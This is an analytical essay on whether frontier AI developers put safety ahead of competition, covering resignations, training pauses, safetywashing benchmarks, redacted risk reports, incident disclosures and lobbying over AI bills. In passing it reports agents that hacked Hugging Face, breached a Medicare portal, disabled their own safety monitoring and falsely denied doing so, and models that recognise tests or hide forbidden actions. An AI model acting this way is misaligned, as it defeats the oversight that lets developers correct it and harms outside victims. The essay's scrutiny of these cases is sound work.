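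This is a costly signal in the strict sense, and it is very good evidence that Coxon believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He left over the prospect of AI that improves itself. He is a witness to what the people building the models are aiming for, but he probably knew little more than other colleagues did about whether the safety team had enough chips.

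Joe Benton, who worked on the safety team, published an account that week saying that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face partly by luck, and he described many former colleagues as terrified. But he gave no figures, didn't describe any request being refused, and stressed that the problem wasn't limited to one company. He mostly proposed disclosure measures, and added that companies that agreed to slow down together would currently risk breaking competition law.

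Leike said that his company had the resources but gave them to other work, whereas Benton says that any company in the race will underinvest in safety, however good its intentions. Giving the safety team more chips would have answered Leike's complaint but not Benton's.

A few public resignations don't show how many safety researchers are unhappy. Suppose two developers each have 500 safety staff. At the first, 100 think safety is badly underfunded, and two of them resign in public. At the second, 300 think so, but still only two resign in public, because their shares are worth more or the job market is worse. Newspapers would report two resignations at each company, even though the second has three times as many unhappy researchers.

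A departing employee's silence is just as hard to interpret. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had reason to fear losing their vested shares if they criticized the company, so a quiet departure before then was not good evidence that the person was satisfied. That month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not cancel those shares, whatever former employees had signed, and said it never had.

Self-selection also biases the accounts of both those who speak out and those who stay. Those who speak out may have a new employer whose work benefits from their account, as Benton did with METR, which evaluates developers. Those who stay hold shares and have usually found some argument for staying. Two people are hard to fit into any simple theory of these choices. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, has stayed while publicly putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Joe Carlsmith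 chose to join with a similar estimate of the danger.

A resignation is most useful when the person makes a claim that others can check, such as "Our requests for chips were refused", rather than one like "The company has lost its way", which may be true but can't be checked. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company gave Nolan an account that falls between these, saying the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Five people are more persuasive than one, but a figure for how many of the early safety researchers are still there would be better evidence.

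### Pauses and promises to pause

Developers do sometimes stop training despite commercial pressure, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. On 18 August Fortune reported that the company had paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and was introducing new security rules. The pause covered some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It described the second pause in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the changes it had made since, such as cutting frontier training off from the live internet.

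OpenAI's two pauses left researchers idle and delayed a model while competitors were close behind. They are the clearest evidence in the record that safety can take priority over speed. But both pauses followed something going wrong, and the first came after an attack on another company. They show that OpenAI will stop to repair a failure that has already happened, but not whether it would stop because its researchers expected one. Its willingness to stop in advance matters more if there might be no chance to recover from the first failure.

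Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is consistent with the calculated bet on which the company was founded. The argument also becomes available exactly when a pause would hurt the company most, because that is when rivals are closest. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as taking the same position, with Anthropic willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but to slow frontier development only if the whole industry did.

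OpenAI's September pause lasted twelve days. OpenAI didn't wait for an agreement among its rivals, and it kept competing afterward. Anthropic's claim that stopping alone achieves nothing therefore looks too strong, at least for short pauses. Anthropic may well be right about a year-long pause, which nobody has tried.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with dated goals. One, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding ways round its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting such gaps. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic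 assessed its own success, but it deserves credit for setting a hard goal in public and meeting it early. However, a company can meet this goal without delaying a product, and a promise to pause is worth having for cases where safety does require a delay.

### The interpretability team's change of direction

On 3 December 2026, two weeks after the listing, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

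A sceptic will argue that commercial pressure explains this shift from long-term research to tools that Anthropic can use on its current products, much as the multitask model would predict.

The dates don't fit well, because Lindsey wrote that the priorities had shifted over the past year, which puts most of the change before the listing. A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, 2025) described the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. The two rival teams gave up on the same goal within a year of each other, most likely because it was harder than they had hoped. But both work for companies in the same race, so a shared commercial pressure would produce the same pattern.

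Lindsey's own reasons are mostly about urgency. Safety staff have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If that continues, somebody will soon have to look inside the models directly. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide that they had done things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

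These are good reasons, and they are compatible with the sceptic's. A company that is building more dangerous models faster will have more emergencies, which will take up more of its best researchers' time. Each reassignment can be right in the circumstances, but the company also chooses the pace that creates those circumstances. Benton would presumably recognize this as the underinvestment he described, even if no researcher lost any compute.

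Anthropic may have abandoned full reverse-engineering because it was a dead end or because the company was in a hurry. Later work by academics and nonprofits with time to spare would help to show which. They shouldn't get much further if it was a dead end. If they do, despite having far less computing power and no access to the newest models, it will look as though Anthropic stopped because it was in a hurry.

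## Publication studies: what developers report and withhold

Outsiders can't see most of a developer's budget, but they can read its papers. Researchers have used those papers to examine whether companies study the dangers of their own products or avoid doing so.

### Counting the papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI released between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open research database, for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex holds nothing by Anthropic, so they also collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites.

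The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing" to find safety research. They then used an OpenAI model to discard false matches and sort the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

On that basis the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting safety in general. They concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while most research on ethics and bias came from universities. The companies' choices also had more influence, because their average paper had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22.

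Strauss and colleagues' headline finding is that only 4% of company papers (67) and 6% of university papers (217) dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. These are percentages of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety research. The researchers found the papers by keyword, and the word "financial" in an abstract was enough for a paper to count. They classified only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones as safety papers. Many of the others presumably describe uses of AI rather than its dangers.

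Dividing their counts by each group's total output is more informative than the headline:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Hallucination and other errors | 16 | 8 |

Companies wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, even though hallucinations embarrass them and have led to lawsuits. But errors also make a product worse, so a company has a commercial reason to study them. Companies wrote much less about medicine, perhaps because several of the universities have medical schools. A company with an engaging chatbot probably has the most to hide about flattery and persuasion, yet the two groups wrote about these topics about equally often. The numbers are small, though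 (6 papers and 16), and none of those papers covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

A count like this measures attention, so it can show that readers who rely on the most-cited research will learn more about alignment than about misdiagnosis, but not why. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. These are very different accusations, because a researcher who sincerely expects AI to escape human control will write about alignment whether or not it helps sales. A count also can't show whether a given paper is honest or what it leaves out.

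The data are incomplete too. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, although companies report a lot of their safety testing there. They also noticed that a major OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations seemed to be missing from their data, which included only 17,709 citations for OpenAI in total.

Publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Reporting suggests that DeepMind may have held research back for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which were not selling chatbots, so secrecy is probably only part of the explanation.

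### Safetywashing

A company can publish many safety scores that reveal little about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later organized the MisAnthropic Statement. They asked whether common safety benchmarks, or standard tests, measure anything besides how capable a model is.

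1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those tests on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. They ranked the models by this score and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

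For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1st to 5th for capability and, in the same order, 1st, 3rd, 2nd, 4th and 5th for safety. Two models' ranks each differ by one place, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A ρ of 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated, and −1 that they were exact opposites.

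| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
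| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. More capable models were also worse at resisting flattery and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

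In one of their examples, Google DeepMind reported scores on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety result. The text of the questions in that part gives the answer, and BBQ's creators meant them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Scores on these easier questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

Even when the correlation is high, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But training a larger model would alone have produced much of the improvement, so the score is poor evidence that the developer put effort into safety.

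In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and again found that some safety tests track capability. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, tracks reasoning ability more closely than it tracks other bias tests. They also found that safety tests with the same label often give conflicting results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) likewise finds that eight safety benchmarks, given to 134 models, measure three separate abilities.

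Results also depend on the choice of metric. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test under one scoring method, but only 0.16 under another. The second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, so results from small groups should be treated with caution, including the 2024 result from 26 models.

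In one set of tests, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but last at recognizing harmless records as harmless. The AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. A developer with a dozen such tests to choose from can nearly always find accurate results that make its model look good.

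### OpenAI's economists

It is hard to detect when a company has chosen a flattering test, so accusations of suppression usually come from people who worked inside one. In late 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. The report relied on four anonymous sources, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The sources said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and described in his farewell message a tension between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

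OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope, and that the team rigorously analysed both benefits and disruption. According to Briefly's excerpt from the same article, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that it is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and people expect it to take responsibility for outcomes.

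Kwon's reply accepts that combining the roles changes the research. A university economist who finds that AI is destroying jobs can just publish the finding, but OpenAI would also have to say what it planned to do about it. That expectation is reasonable, but it gives the company a reason to withhold a finding until it has a solution to offer, and some problems have no solution.

The evidence of suppression is still weak. Nobody has named a finished study that OpenAI refused to release, and "more guarded" could mean anything from censorship to stricter internal review.

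### Anthropic's August report

The evidence about Anthropic is better, because an outsider, METR, read both the public and the private version of the same document. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the fuller private version. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

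The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which made the acceleration look smaller than the company thought it might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

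METR's own estimate is very uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. With a range that wide, nobody could have known in August whether the true figure was above or below two, and that was a good reason to publish the doubt.

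Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

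METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious safety argument, because if Anthropic explained exactly how it had sped up its research, rivals could copy the methods, and a report meant to warn about acceleration would add to it.

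The same details are also worth a great deal of money. McCandlish acknowledged that they were commercially sensitive and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers can't tell from the published text whether a redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead. Only someone who had seen the evidence and had no stake in the company could say which passages were dangerous to publish.

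Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including the criticism of the August report, but METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". OpenAI, by contrast, is accused of not releasing findings at all.

METR (2026) had already criticized the evidence in May, when it judged that the February edition of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that had too few respondents and whose questions were too broad. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

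### Disclosures that hurt the discloser

Developers also publish findings that a purely self-interested company would have withheld. The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's safety classifiers that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Admitting this gives critics a reason to doubt the company's other assurances.

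Developers now also admit in system cards that some models show signs of knowing when they are being tested. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Such admissions weaken the good results in the same documents, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested.

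Withholding the result might not have kept it secret, however. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A developer loses little by being the first to report something that an outside body is likely to find anyway.

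The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's published incidents. By mid-October 2026 the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some involved outside victims, such as Hugging Face, who could have reported the incidents themselves. Others happened entirely inside OpenAI. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Outsiders would probably never have learned of these cases otherwise, so disclosing them is stronger evidence of candour.

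Developers can also disclose incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For those three months, readers of OpenAI's account of its own failures would have thought it more complete than it was.

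### The findings nobody can count

Suppose one developer completes 100 safety studies, of which 60 are reassuring and 40 are alarming. It publishes 90% of the reassuring studies and 40% of the alarming ones, or 54 and 16. A second developer completes only 70 studies, 54 reassuring and 16 alarming, and publishes them all. The two developers have identical public records, in which 23% of studies are alarming, but 40% of the studies the first developer completed were alarming.

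Readers can't use a bibliography or a list of admissions to tell these two developers apart, because both have published 16 alarming studies, which include the admissions. The admissions prove that a company doesn't hide everything, but they don't show whether it has other alarming studies, such as the first developer's 24 unpublished ones. To tell the two apart, readers need a list of studies compiled before the results were known. Researchers used roughly this method to catch drug companies publishing trials selectively.

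The closest equivalent in AI is METR's practice of stating what a company removed from its reviews. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, record that Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their October review but made no redactions. The assessment that had lost most of its best evidence came two weeks later. METR (2026) then summarized Mythos 5.2's abilities for that model's system card, disclosing only that Anthropic had the chance to edit the text.

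These statements suggest that Anthropic redacts heavily on the speed of its own research and little on misalignment. This is what we would expect if it redacts for security, as it argues, but also if it is protecting its most valuable trade secrets. The statements also cover only work that METR knew about. For outsiders to learn what happened to other work, developers would have to publish lists of the studies they began and the outcome of each. OpenAI could respond to its former economists with such a list without releasing any unpublished results.

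## Case record: what developers have lobbied for

Developers choose which findings legislators see and also lobby them on how to respond. Their requests have varied widely depending on whether a law was strict, was mild or would override other laws.

### The main bills

California's SB 1047 (2024) was the first American bill to put heavy safety duties on frontier developers. It would have required them to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models, and it would have allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress.

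Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047 in July 2024, mainly so that the state could not penalize a company before any harm had happened. Legislators adopted many of them. In August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

People still disagree about how to describe Anthropic's position. Lansing, citing a July news report, writes that the company opposed the bill. Amodei gave his own account in a post on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 describes in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. The August letter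 supports Amodei's account of Anthropic's final position, but Lansing is right that the company opposed the bill at first.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Perlo (2025) reported for NBC News on 8 September that Anthropic was the first major technology company to endorse it. Newsom signed it three weeks later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass all three. He later added that it had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

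CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. This fits Amodei's belief that SB 1047 needed at least one big company not to fight it.

In Washington the main dispute has been over preemption. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The ban's supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. The legal research group LawAI argued that any new ban would need some real federal AI policy alongside it to win over enough Democratic senators, so preemption became something Congress could trade for safety rules.

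Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such a trade in June 2026. Their draft bill would require large developers to disclose and address catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also required outside audits. In July they introduced a version of it as the FRONTIER Act.

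The costs in this table are rough judgments based on what each measure would make a developer do.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others | Likely cost to these companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Elon Musk of xAI in favour | High: audits, shutdown capability, lawsuits | Vetoed |
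| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | Wanted federal law to override state laws | – | A saving | Removed by the Senate |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed | Did not endorse; later proposed a federal version | Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did much of what it required | Low | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported | Later proposed a federal version | – | Low | Law |
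| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported | Proposed a federal version | – | Higher, if it is the strongest state law, as Amodei believes | Law |
| Federal preemption, 2026 | Only with a federal regime at least as strict as its own framework | Yes, once Congress has adopted the core of the state laws | xAI sued to block a Colorado law | A saving, depending on the federal rules | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Circulated its own draft | Had published its own plan | – | Moderate: audits by evaluators who must meet standards, offset by preemption | Not passed by early December |

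xAI went to court instead of Congress. It sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's AI Act. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and within days the court had blocked enforcement, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. Musk's support for SB 1047 doesn't make this inconsistent, because the Colorado law was mostly about discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophe. But it shows how cheaply a developer can get rid of a state law when the federal government is on its side.

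The FRONTIER Act may have to be reintroduced, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress.

### Money

Lobbying is a small expense for a frontier developer. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but it had many subjects besides AI to lobby on.

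Elections cost far more. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political groups for state elections. The dollar figures are opening commitments made well before the November vote, not total spending.

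Anthropic's gift was nearly 28 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2024. As a signal of support for regulation, the gift cost more than a speech, and it helps candidates who would vote for rules that bind Anthropic. It also earns the gratitude of the people who will write those rules, which would benefit the company whatever it believed about regulation.

Brockman's money is harder to attribute to a company. He gave it personally, and OpenAI spoke well of the RAISE Act in its 2026 plan. A legislator trying to work out what OpenAI wanted in New York would have had to decide whether to count its president's donations as evidence.

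### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI law on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text was last edited on 29 September, with the findings section empty, the penalties blank and the title undecided. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the draft does not name Anthropic, but that a company spokesperson confirmed it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the plan the company had published in June.

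The Commerce Department would regulate developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Those that also met a $500 million revenue threshold would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Critics thought this threshold was too high. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the figures came directly from California law and did not affect companies' liability or the government's other powers. He added that it was probably time to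 reconsider the figures.

The figures match those in California's SB 53, where they define the disasters a company must plan for, so a high figure reduces the planning required. In Anthropic's draft, they also limit when the government can act. The word "imminent" may matter more than either number. If a model would help a terrorist group build a weapon over the next year, a company could easily plan for that danger, but an official might struggle to persuade a judge that it was imminent.

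Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. FRONTIER, by contrast, would require evaluators to meet standards. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Critics say bond-rating agencies have done something similar. Cimino mainly answered that a revised text would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators, but that change would help only if some state set them.

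The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington to block a model, and the court could initially suspend the model for 45 days. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm to the developer, users and the public from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving it available.

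Cimino said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals. He argued that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof couldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplaces failed because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

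The draft is stronger here than some of the criticism suggests. By Mowshowitz's own account, a court could issue a temporary order without notifying the developer. But the department would need evidence to get one, and its best source inside the company would be an evaluator the company had chosen and paid.

Stanciuc reports that the draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. This looks like a response to the government directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. But that directive was an export control, and Cimino said the draft did not affect export controls. If he is right, the government could use one to take a model off the market again.

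The draft largely resembles FRONTIER on preemption. Both would displace state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and leave laws on child safety alone. Anthropic's text would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak.

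Cimino said only a very strong federal standard would justify overriding the states, and that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough". The revision would leave states a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model and in setting standards for evaluators. He suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft to FRONTIER in three areas: security requirements, the handling of models that break out of containment, and provisions on AI that automates AI research. A developer's experience is most useful to a legislator on these subjects. Despite that experience, Anthropic wrote weak rules for its own inspectors.

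Critics held Anthropic's draft to an ordinary standard. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations sent the Senate a letter setting out minimum terms for a federal law. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, audits to be mandatory and independent, and states to remain free to go further. Anthropic's draft, last edited on 29 September, made audits mandatory, though critics doubted the auditors' independence. It did not have the government set binding safety standards or leave states free to go further.

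Amodei took responsibility for the draft in his December post. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, but that his team had gone too far by producing what looked like a complete bill and had made the preemption clause too broad. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he also said that he had not read the draft and that Anthropic's position had not changed. He explained that if the draft had been a serious attempt to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

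This is hard to reconcile with the company's position in October, when its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Whether the effort was serious also matters less than Amodei implies, because a congressional office may use a clause even if the chief executive has not read it.

### Applying the three tests

A legislator can test a company's request by asking whether the rule would bind the company, whether it would cost rivals more, and whether the text the company proposes in private is as strict as what it calls for in public.

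The leaked draft would constrain Anthropic only slightly. The company already publishes safety plans and risk reports, and it lets METR staff work inside the company. Federal penalties would be new, but SB 53 already penalizes companies that break the commitments in their safety frameworks. The government had shown in June that it could take two Anthropic models off the market without going to court. The draft would give the company more protection against a repeat, at least from officials who weren't relying on export controls.

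The draft would raise rivals' costs less than Anthropic's harshest critics would expect. After Amodei's December post, some people on social media accused him of using regulation to hurt open-source competitors. A company with that aim would want expensive, licensed evaluators and a regulator who could keep adding requirements. The draft instead allows cheap evaluators who certify themselves, which would do little to raise anyone's costs. Other parts of the draft could still hurt rivals. The low computing threshold might cover more small developers, and a developer that has let people download its model can't recall it if a court orders a suspension. But critics can't consistently say that the evaluator rules are both too weak and designed to hurt rivals.

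It fails the test of private text. Anthropic had warned in its June framework that companies would seek out lenient evaluators, and described several ways to prevent this.

| | Public framework, June 2026 | Private draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' quality | Published standards, possibly licences and government ratings | Registration and self-certification |
| Evaluators' pay | Government money or a common fund | The developer may pay |
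| Blocking a model | A range of options, from agency action to court orders | Court orders only |
| Later changes | An agency could update guidance as AI advances | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| Preemption | Only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Included, although the rules are weaker than that |

The company retreated by leaving the standards for evaluators out of its draft and by offering preemption in exchange for less than it had said it would accept. Including the court process wasn't a retreat, because it was among the framework's options. The company had also spent the year promoting state laws that its draft would have displaced.

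Anthropic's position on SB 1047 passes the first test, since the bill would have put real duties on the company even after the amendments. Its largest rivals would have had similar duties, so Anthropic had little relative advantage to gain. Anthropic's August letter to the governor was public. But the amendments weakened the bill for everyone, including Anthropic, and the company's final support was so hedged that Newsom could veto the bill without contradicting the company.

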